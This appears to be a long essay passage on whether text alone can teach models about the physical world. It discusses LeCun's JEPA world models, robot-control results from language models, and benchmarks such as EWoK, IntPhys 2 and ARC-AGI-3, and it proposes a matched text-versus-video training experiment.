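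The model could not have improved so much on new words unless it already had information about them relevant to the senses. In training, it may mainly have learned how people use the rating scale. But the improvement depended on the form of the task. Training on questions and answers about the senses improved its ratings much less.

Even perfect ratings would show only a limited kind of knowledge. Anyone who has read about football can say that kicking involves the foot and score well on that question, but knowing this doesn't help them kick a ball. The models did worst on motor features, even though rating those features requires only this kind of knowledge.

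Text-only models may have gaps in their knowledge of the physical world partly because people seldom write about how they move. Writers also leave out what every reader can see. *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023) mentions that text rarely gives the colour of things whose colour is obvious. A model therefore has to infer what a child would see at a glance. Models can partly do this, and larger ones do it better.

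Text is therefore a good source for the relations and similarities between things, and for facts that somebody thought worth mentioning. It is a poor source for exact distances, fine visual differences within a category, and the details of movement. Many people have written instructions for tying a shoelace, but hardly any of them mention how hard to pull.

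## Prediction and action in the physical world

LeCun wants machines to watch video and take actions so that they learn what text leaves out. In 2022 he introduced a design for this, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network encodes camera input as a list of numbers, and another predicts how those numbers will change after an action. A planner then searches for the actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to a goal. Other companies have meanwhile connected models derived from language models to robots, so both approaches now have results.

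### Why predict an encoding instead of a picture

Suppose that a dropped bottle is equally likely to roll left or right, and a network has to predict the next video frame. One pixel will be white (1) if the bottle rolls left and black (0) if it rolls right. If the network predicts a brightness of c, its expected squared error is

½(1 − c)² + ½c²

which is smallest at c = ½, a medium grey. The same thing happens wherever the bottle might end up, so the best prediction by this measure is a blurred average with two faint bottles in it. LeCun's example, in a July 2026 talk covered by The Next Web, is a camera panning across a room. The network has no way of knowing what is about to come into view.

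Predicted pictures blur when a model has to give a single best guess. NVIDIA's autoregressive Cosmos models give a probability to each possible video token and draw one, so they can produce a sharp picture of one outcome, such as a bottle rolling left. A better argument against predicting pictures is that most of the effort goes into detail that doesn't matter. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. A JEPA can leave out the grass and keep the path of a moving object.

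Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a particularly simple version, which LeCun co-wrote. If oₜ is the video frame at time t and aₜ is the action taken, the model computes

zₜ = encoder(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = predictor(zₜ, aₜ)

and training reduces the squared distance between the prediction ẑₜ₊₁ and the encoding zₜ₊₁ of the frame that actually followed.

If the encoder turns every frame into the same list of numbers, every prediction is perfect and the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it by adding a second term to the loss, which is small only if the encodings of different frames spread out equally in every direction. To compute this term, the program projects the encodings onto 1,024 random directions and checks whether they form a bell curve along each one, which identical encodings do not.

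V-JEPA 2 instead avoids collapse by using a second copy of the encoder to produce the targets. The copy's parameters slowly follow those of the first encoder, but training never adjusts them directly to make the targets easier to predict. Maes and colleagues note that theorists still don't fully understand why this works.

To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the goal as z_g and looks for the sequence of H actions that minimises the distance between ẑ_H and z_g. This distance plays the same role as the energy LeCun would like to use to score text. The usual search method is to try many random sequences, keep the best few, generate similar ones, and repeat.

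### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, tried this on real robots. They first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the encodings of the hidden parts. Then they froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The data included the arm's movements but not its intended task or whether it succeeded.

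They tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, using one ordinary camera. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task. Octo, the comparison model, was trained by behaviour cloning on over a million robot runs and then on the dataset from which the 62 hours came.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
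| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For picking and placing, the researchers gave the system three photographs showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. People had therefore divided the task into stages beforehand, much as they did for the million-step Tower of Hanoi. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

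In one laboratory, Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with a version of Cosmos that generates video by diffusion. Cosmos reached the target position 80% of the time but never managed to pick up and place an object. It took four minutes to plan each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidate actions. At those speeds, planning the 18 actions of a pick-and-place task takes 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos's slower planning supports LeCun's claim that generating every pixel is wasteful. The comparison is weaker evidence about the quality of the predictions, because Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from.

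The experiment also bears on LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old. A million hours of video is more than 60 times the 16,000 hours a child has been awake by that age, yet the robot needed photographs to move a cup across a table. A large amount of visual data is not enough by itself, even with a training objective that LeCun approves of. But the robot had little experience of acting, while a child has thousands of hours of it.

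### Results from 2026

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Observer calls this the largest seed round in European start-up history. The company plans to work on industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. At the time, it had no product or research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it "starts with fundamental research" and could not release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In September, TechCrunch ran a piece headlined "World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets", according to a listing on the news site ClawBeat. The public evidence for JEPAs therefore comes mostly from LeCun's academic collaborators and from Meta, his former employer.

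The largest test so far is from Meta. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They wanted to know whether a world model improves predictably with more computing, as language models do. The prediction error L followed

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, E is the error that remains however large C gets, and the other letters are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two larger ones closely.

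On data from a real robot, E was 0.218, and the curve had already fallen to about 0.22 at the largest amount of computing in the study. Zholus and colleagues conclude that the models were close to their limit with this data and training method.

They then ran the models on a real robot arm, giving them one photograph of the final state and no intermediate ones. They also tested π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

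| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Photograph | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Photograph | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5 | 0 | 53 |

Zholus and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the models, which had different training and different kinds of goal. The zero for π₀.₅ on lifting is especially misleading, because a model that picks up and places objects 53% of the time must be able to lift them. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was rare in its training data, so it probably failed to connect the instruction with the movement. RoboJEPA avoids this problem because its goal is a photograph instead of a verbal instruction, but somebody has to arrange the scene and photograph the result before the robot can start.

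RoboJEPA's 27% success rate at picking and placing is also far below V-JEPA 2's 65% to 80%. The set-ups differ in several ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is that V-JEPA 2 had the intermediate photographs.

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes two May 2026 papers, both co-written by LeCun, on whether a JEPA learns the true state of a scene or just whatever is easiest to predict. One proves that a particular JEPA recovers the hidden variables behind its images, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. The guarantee holds only if these variables follow a normal distribution and the data covers the possible states evenly.

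The second condition is hard to meet in practice because most robot data come from machines or people trying to complete a task. When the researchers moved a simulated two-jointed arm evenly through its positions, they could recover the joint angles from the model's encoding with an R² of about 0.95. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5.

The other paper measured how easily such planners fail when the scene looks different. In a simulated task of pushing an object into position, one model succeeded about 51% of the time. Changing the pushing agent's colour cut this to about 12%, and changing the background colour cut it to about 6%. This may be because the JEPA training objective, though meant to make the encoder discard irrelevant detail, only favours discarding detail that can't be predicted. A background that never changes is perfectly predictable, so the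 objective doesn't push the encoder to discard it.

The two groups also disagree about how well prediction error indicates a model's planning performance. Zholus and colleagues found that it was a good guide. In the experiments with changed colours it was a poor one, because successful and failed plans had similar errors. Both findings can be right if prediction error is a good guide in familiar-looking scenes but not in altered ones.

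### Errors in a predicted future

A JEPA that plans several actions ahead predicts each later state from its own earlier predictions, so the compounding-error argument applies to it too. Assran et al. and Zholus et al. both call these predictions autoregressive. Assran et al. list error accumulation among the main obstacles to long-range planning, and Maes et al. say the same of their model. LeCun, who designed JEPA and considers this problem fatal for language models, co-wrote the Assran and Maes papers.

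How quickly the errors grow depends on the physical situation. Suppose that each prediction adds an error of ε to an object's position, and that any earlier error is multiplied by g at each step. After H steps the error is

ε(1 + g + g² + … + gᴴ⁻¹)

With ε = 1 millimetre, this comes to:

| Steps ahead | Errors shrink (g = 0.9) | Errors persist (g = 1) | Errors grow (g = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
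| 5 | 4.1 mm | 5 mm | 6.1 mm |
| 10 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm | 15.9 mm |
| 50 | 9.9 mm | 50 mm | 1.16 m |

A ball rolling into a bowl is like the first column, because it ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, while a ball balanced on a ridge is like the last column.

The standard remedy is for the robot to carry out only the first few actions of its plan, take a new camera image, and replan from it. If it replans every five steps, its position estimates in the last column are never off by more than 6.1 millimetres, however long the task. V-JEPA 2 replanned after every action.

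Replanning keeps the starting point accurate, but it doesn't make the distant future easier to predict. If an obstacle stands between the robot's hand and the goal, the hand must first move away from the goal, and the planner will choose this detour only if it predicts far enough ahead to show the benefit. V-JEPA 2 planned only one action ahead in the comparison with Cosmos, which is one reason it needed photographs of the intermediate stages. Planning further ahead also takes much more computation, since the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

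Zholus and colleagues set up the obstacle problem in simulation. At first, bigger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones. They traced this to training the models to continue from their own predictions for only two steps. When they increased this to ten steps and raised the image resolution in the last phase of training, performance improved steadily with the amount of computing. Small models still tended to get stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle. Training a model on its own output is also the remedy for exposure bias in language models.

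A robot can detect some mistakes by looking again but can't undo them. If it drops and breaks a glass, it can see the damage, but no plan will put the glass back together.

Language models can use the same remedy. A coding agent that runs a test after each change, for example, can use the results to replan. The robot stays on course because of feedback from its camera, which a system can use without a JEPA.

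### Language models that control robots

Researchers were using language models with robots before ChatGPT. In April 2022, Google's SayCan used one to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Other software carried out the movements. In a study that predates its latest models, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move.

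Newer models can handle more of the robot control. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and reported substantial advances in controlling physical robots, even on tasks the model had never explicitly trained for (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi). In Anthropic's video, robots under the model's control solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. On RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 beat the other leading general models that used the same software, and most systems built specifically for robots.

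RoboDojo tests general knowledge as well as dexterity, which makes that result less surprising. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, its 42 tasks include arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number and inserting tubes into a rack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which briefly led the ranking in September, did very well on tasks like the first but poorly on those that needed precision. The best specialised robot models showed the opposite pattern, so a few more precision tasks could have changed the ranking.

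*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a different test, which the research firm Artificial Analysis published on 25 November. Nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save notes for itself before being tested in scenes with a new layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks.

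All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts they got only five dishes into the dishwasher. They had particular trouble with grasping. Each time a robot got a box onto a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms instead of using its fingers.

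A model's performance also depends on the software that connects it to the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by another group, Robocurve, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded every time and typically took four minutes.

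Whole jobs are much harder than single tasks. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark released on 28 November, has 16 complete workflows, such as preparing a drink in a simulated café. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that the model Fable 5.2 finished five of them when controlling free-floating grippers and a movable camera. None of the nine models tested finished any workflow when controlling a simulated robot with a body and two arms. Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 separate short tasks, each with the starting position already prepared.

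LeCun's formula would predict roughly these numbers for a robot that can't recover from mistakes. If a workflow consisted of five short tasks, each with an independent 46-in-80 chance of success, about one in 16 workflows would succeed. The number five is hypothetical, but the example shows that even a fairly capable robot could easily score zero.

Google DeepMind has the best result from a real workplace. Its Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced on 10 November, controlled the humanoid robot Apollo 2 on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them on trays in the order each car needed. After some weeks of additional training, it succeeded 96% of the time in what DeepMind calls a pilot, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). It also filled gaps in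 the trays by itself. Without any corrections, a success rate of 96% per bracket would mean that only about two-thirds of ten-bracket trays were right.

A robot should do best at a narrow, repeated task like this one. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives DeepMind's figures for the previous version, which succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, says developers have to choose between accuracy in specific situations and a broad range of abilities, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

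### Which of LeCun's claims this answers

None of these systems learned from text alone. Parada (2025) explains in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* that the original Gemini Robotics was built on Gemini 2.0, which works with text, images, audio and video. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on the MIT website, still calls agents like Claude "LLMs" but notes that they have moved beyond text. These systems' success with robots therefore doesn't show that text contains enough information about the physical world. If anything, the need for cameras and extra robot training supports LeCun's claim that it doesn't.

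The results do count against his broader claim that the methods behind language models can't deal with the physical world. Observer quotes him arguing in June 2026 that data from cameras, robots and other sensors are messier and harder to predict than language, and therefore require a different approach. But the bins at Mercedes-Benz were full of loose parts, and the robot had to find them with its cameras. A developer can evidently get useful actions out of continuous, noisy data without first building a JEPA. The results don't show whether this works well enough for general intelligence.

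LeCun answers by pointing to what robots still can't do. In the July talk, he said there are no domestic robots, no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, and no machines that can match a ten-year-old or even a house cat. People who build robots largely agree that today's machines are limited. In The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*, Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense says that "most of the humanoids you see are being teleoperated" or follow very specific routines.

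However, predictions about what robots can't do have not held up well. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a roboticist who devised household tasks he expected to be very difficult, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. Robots did them within months. He had thought that some of the tasks would require a sense of force, but cameras were enough. The robots learned each task from hundreds of demonstrations by a person with a remote control, so LeCun could fairly reply that a ten-year-old needs only a few.

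Speed is another weakness. GPT-6 Astra has to pause for seconds between movements, and Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Understanding Robots that it was "not very useful" for now, although its abilities had shocked people. Other kinds of models are slow too. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action, and RoboJEPA's largest model needs several seconds to plan, even on multiple processors.

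The comparison with a cat also doesn't favour one design over another, since no robot with a JEPA comes close to a cat either. To show that language-model methods are the obstacle, LeCun would need a JEPA that clearly outperforms them with the same robot and similar training data, and nobody has published one. In June he said that better language models could be one way forward but "kind of a slow way", which is milder than his claim in September that they are not a viable path at all. He said of his own company's goal, "It's not going to happen next year."

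## Tests that separate linguistic from grounded competence

The leading robot-control models were trained on text and images together, so their results don't show what they learned from each kind of data. Finding out requires tests that a model can't pass with knowledge from text alone, and most existing tests don't meet that condition.

### Formal, functional and grounded competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, divide the ability to use language into two parts. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, for example that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are", not "is". Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, social sense and keeping track of a situation.

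Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction between formal and functional competence on evidence from the human brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read or produce sentences but not when they do arithmetic or read computer code. Some people who have lost nearly all their language can still play chess. People with semantic dementia can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are orange. Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models had almost mastered formal competence in English, while their functional competence was patchy. Some of their examples of weaknesses, such as arithmetic with large numbers, are now out of date.

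Mahowald and colleagues say that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence, because people put so much of what they know into words. Functional competence is therefore not the same as contact with the world. *Large Language Models* (2023) compares their distinction between formal and functional competence to Bender and Koller's contrast between form and meaning, and to one in Browning and LeCun's essay.

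The dispute about text therefore needs a different distinction. Linguistic competence here means any ability that regularities in text can explain. Grounded competence is the ability to predict and act in situations where text does not supply the relevant features.

| Task | Formal or functional | Can text alone teach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "are" after "the keys to the cabinet" | Formal | Yes |
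| Prove a lemma in Lean | Functional | Yes |
| Explain why a wet rope might snap | Functional | Yes |
| Predict how an unfamiliar cloth will fall | Functional | Disputed |

Some researchers also question the original distinction. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) points out that language and thought could use different brain areas in adults and still have developed together. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looks for the same division inside language models. Neither paper affects the argument about data, because the location of an ability in a network doesn't show what data the network learned it from.

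### Why ordinary benchmarks don't settle it

A model may have seen a test's answers in its training text, a problem called contamination. Keeping the questions private helps, but a model can still benefit from having seen many similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reports a sign of this in Google's Gemini 3. The puzzles are grids of coloured cells, which the model receives as numbers. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 correctly called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", although the prompt never mentioned the colour code.

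Another control is to replace the facts. *SynthWorlds* (2025) builds two sets of documents with the same structure, one about real people and places and the other about invented ones. A model then answers matching questions about each, and

knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

A large difference in performance between the two worlds means the model was relying on memorized facts. A model that does equally well in both has reasoned from the documents, but this is still linguistic competence, since the documents supply every fact it needs. Patel and Pavlick's rotated compass labels worked in a similar way.

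The text of a question can also reveal its answer. If a question asks which organ a scan shows and only one of the four options fits the patient's symptoms, a model can answer without the scan. Researchers check for this by withholding the images. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark where guessing would give 26%, commercial models averaged about 73% with the images and 51% without them, so they kept more than half of their advantage over guessing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64% without the images. The paper attributes this to ordinary exam technique, such as ruling out options, and not to contamination.

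*Watch Before You Answer* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about videos without showing them the videos. Every family of models scored more than 20 points above guessing. This included language models that had never been trained on images or video, so their knowledge must have come from text.

*MIRAGE* (2026) found that models sometimes describe an image they haven't received and reason from the description. Its "mirage score" is

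accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The mirage score is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. It was above one half for every combination of model and benchmark tested, because accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. The score overstates the problem because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that gets 45% right with the images and guesses without them has a mirage score of 0.56, even if the questions contain no clues to their answers.

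Models can also answer some questions correctly without seeing them. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) presents a Polish benchmark and includes a version with the image and answer options but no question. A model that still does well is using cues in the image or options that are unrelated to the question.

The hardest problem is that nearly all leading models are multimodal. When one answers a written question about a falling glass, the answer could draw on videos of falling glasses. Comparing it with an older text-only model doesn't help much, because the two also differ in size, training and much else, as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did in the word-rating study by Xu, Peng and colleagues. The proper control is a pair of models that differ only in their training data.

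### EWoK

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, wrote a test of basic physical and social knowledge that makes memorised sentences useless. Each item has two situations and two conclusions. In one situation, a piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left. In the other, Ali turns right. The conclusions are that the piano is to Ali's right and that it is to Ali's left. A model gets full marks if it finds each conclusion more probable after the situation it belongs to:

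P(right | turns left) > P(right | turns right)

P(left | turns right) > P(left | turns left)

Both sides of each comparison contain the same conclusion, so it doesn't matter how common that sentence is in the training text. A program that only added up word vectors scored 39%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so simple word association doesn't work either.

The dataset has 4,374 items in 11 areas. People scored 95%, and the best of 20 open models, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored 80%. In the two areas where the models did best and worst, the results were:

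| Area | People | Average model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 100% | 86% | 95% |
| Spatial relations | 96% | 62% | 75% |

Ivanova and colleagues also made five versions of the test with different names, objects and places. The changes shouldn't matter, but they moved the scores of two small models by seven points, compared with two points for people. But many people wrongly accepted that a bakery to the north of someone would be to the south once that person turned around.

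The models had at most 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. EWoK also can't show whether a model has grounded competence, because a model could learn everything in it from text. A perfect score by a text-only model would show that people have written enough about things like pianos and left turns for a model to learn the answers. The models' weakness in spatial relations is interesting mainly as a hint about where training on images might help.

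### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a system can spot physically impossible events on video. The method comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. The ball should change course only when the brick is there, so two versions are possible and two are impossible. Other scenes involve objects that vanish, change shape or jump from place to place while something blocks the view.

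This design has the withheld-image control built in. Half the videos show possible events and the question is always the same, so a model that can't see the video will score 50%.

Researchers ask a multimodal language model whether the video is plausible. A video-prediction model can't answer questions, so they measure its surprise instead, which *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes as the distance between what the model predicted and what the video then showed. Surprise should be greater for the impossible event. Three people judged each of the 1,416 videos, and the majority judgment counted. The table gives accuracy in percent on this test and on its simpler predecessor.

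| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos, 4 billion parameters | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | | 53.8 | 53.2 |

On the original test, the models trained to predict video did far better than Gemini, as LeCun would expect. On the harder test, which has realistic scenes and moving cameras, that lead almost disappeared. Despite all its video training, V-JEPA 2 scored only a few points above chance. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title, which fits the evidence from kittens that were carried around instead of walking.

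These scores are from August 2025, and the language models in the table are several generations old, so the scores aren't evidence of what multimodal models can't do now. IntPhys 2 does show that a model can score almost perfectly on one test of physical understanding and fail another that looks much the same to a person.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game unlike existing ones. The games assume only what the designers call core knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist, collide and fall.

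Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished it. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. The score for each level is

(actions a typical successful person needed / actions the AI needed)²

with a cap for doing better than people. An AI that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

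ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, now reports results from two setups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. In the adapted one, it uses its developer's memory features, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize), *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Decoder) and *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (thezvi) show how quickly scores rose after the launch.

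| 2026 | Model | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI was not alone at the top. ARC Prize also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

The gap between the setups is mostly about memory. The Decoder reports that OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score to the setup discarding the model's reasoning after every action. A person who forgot their train of thought after each move would struggle too. ARC Prize says it keeps the standard setup because it treats all developers alike and because a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions.

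In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people. In a separate trial with coding tools, Astra wrote programs that modelled a maze with moving guards, then compared their predictions with what happened. These programs were a world model in the full sense, built for a game Astra had never seen.

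Practice on similar games may explain some of the rise. The Decoder compares Claude Opus 5's jump with its much smaller gain over its predecessor on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. But even after training on the format, a model still had to work out the rules of the private games.

ARC-AGI-3 provides good evidence that language-model systems can learn by acting, but almost none about sensory grounding. A list of 4,096 numbers describes each grid completely, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. The system never has to judge how slippery or heavy an object is, or recognize one half hidden in shadow. ARC Prize warns that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

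### Two models that differ only in their data

A decisive experiment would train two autoregressive models of the same size on the same text and add video to one model's training data. Both would predict tokens and generate them one at a time, so any difference between their results would come from the data.

Matching them is harder than it sounds, because the extra data takes extra computation. A common estimate of the arithmetic operations needed for training is

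C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose both models have 8 billion parameters and train on 2 trillion tokens of text, and one also trains on 1 trillion tokens of video. Training takes about 9.6 × 10²² operations for the text model and 14.4 × 10²² for the video model. To make up the difference, the text model could train on half of its text a second time. A third model should train on the same video with the frames in random order. It would get the same images and use the same computation, but it couldn't learn how things move. If the videos have speech or captions, all three models need those words as text.

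The test would use physical outcomes that nobody has written about. After finalizing the training data, the researchers could make a thousand new objects, such as oddly cut cloths with weights sewn into them, drop each one over a frame and record how it falls. Few people can calculate how a weighted cloth will drape, and hardly anyone describes it. Rigid blocks would be a poor choice, because a model could use textbook physics to calculate when they topple.

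The text model and the video model would get the same written measurements and choose among several possible outcomes. A photograph would give the video model information that the text model lacks, so the test would measure visual perception instead of knowledge. Later, the researchers could attach the same camera encoder to both models, train each on the same small set of examples, and have them handle the cloths with a robot arm.

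The probabilities the models assign to the actual outcome are more informative than their accuracy. If the text model assigns it 0.5 and the video model 0.8, the video added log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, on that item. The average over all items estimates the value of sensory data, as defined in the mug and cupboards example, at least for these two models. With a thousand objects and accuracy around 70%, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the experiment could detect a gap of five points but not a gap of one. The researchers would also have to train each model more than once, since two runs on identical data can differ.

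LeCun's argument implies that the video model will have a clear lead, and that more text won't remove it. Someone who thinks text is enough should expect the lead to shrink towards zero as the models and their training text grow. The experiment therefore needs to be repeated at several sizes.

| Result | Claim it would embarrass |
|---|---|
| The text model catches up with more text and computation | Text carries too little of the world |
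| The gap stays or widens at every size | Text is enough, given scale |
| Ordered video helps no more than scrambled video | Watching teaches a model how things move |
| Robot experience helps a lot and video hardly at all | The volume of sensory data is what matters |
| The video model gets far ahead by predicting video tokens | Next-token prediction can't learn from video |

LeCun could be right about the data and wrong about the objective, combining the second and last rows. If the ordered video didn't help, he could fairly reply that predicting video tokens is a bad way to learn from it. The researchers would then need to train another model on the same video with a JEPA objective.

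A critic could still say that a text model didn't understand cloth, even if it predicted and handled every cloth correctly. No behaviour could refute that claim, so, like Bender and Koller's remarks on translation programs, it isn't a claim about capability. A defender who answers every failure by saying that the model needs more text, without saying how much, also makes a claim that no behaviour could refute.

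### How close recent studies come

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) explains why most multimodal models can't be used to separate linguistic from grounded competence. They start from a language model already trained on text, so researchers can't tell what the later training added. The paper instead trains models from scratch on different mixtures of text, video, captioned images and video with recorded actions. These models predict tokens for text but use diffusion for images, so changing the data also changes the training objective.

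*More Than Seeing* (October 2026) comes closest to the matched design. It varies the visual content in training while controlling other factors. Visual content made almost no difference to how well the models predicted pure text or to their general language scores, which counts against the idea that sight improves a model's command of language as a whole. But visual content did improve spatial reasoning, even on text-only questions. Spatial relations were also where the models tested on EWoK were weakest.

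These results give each side some support. Spatial reasoning improved with more data and larger models whether or not they had the visual content, so models could still learn more from text. The visual content still added something that the text had not supplied at those sizes. Gains were less consistent on tasks that depend more on explicit rules or prior knowledge, including some on physical common sense. Standard questions about physical common sense may be a poor test of what grounding adds, since people can write them only about things they can already put into words.

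Adding more written descriptions of what things look like may not substitute for visual data. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) varied the share of visual description in a language model's training text from 0% to 100%. In one example, about why a colour looks the same under different light, the model with 25% answered correctly and the models with more answered incorrectly. One example proves little, but the matched experiment could test the idea inexpensively by adding a text model whose extra training consists of written descriptions of the same videos.
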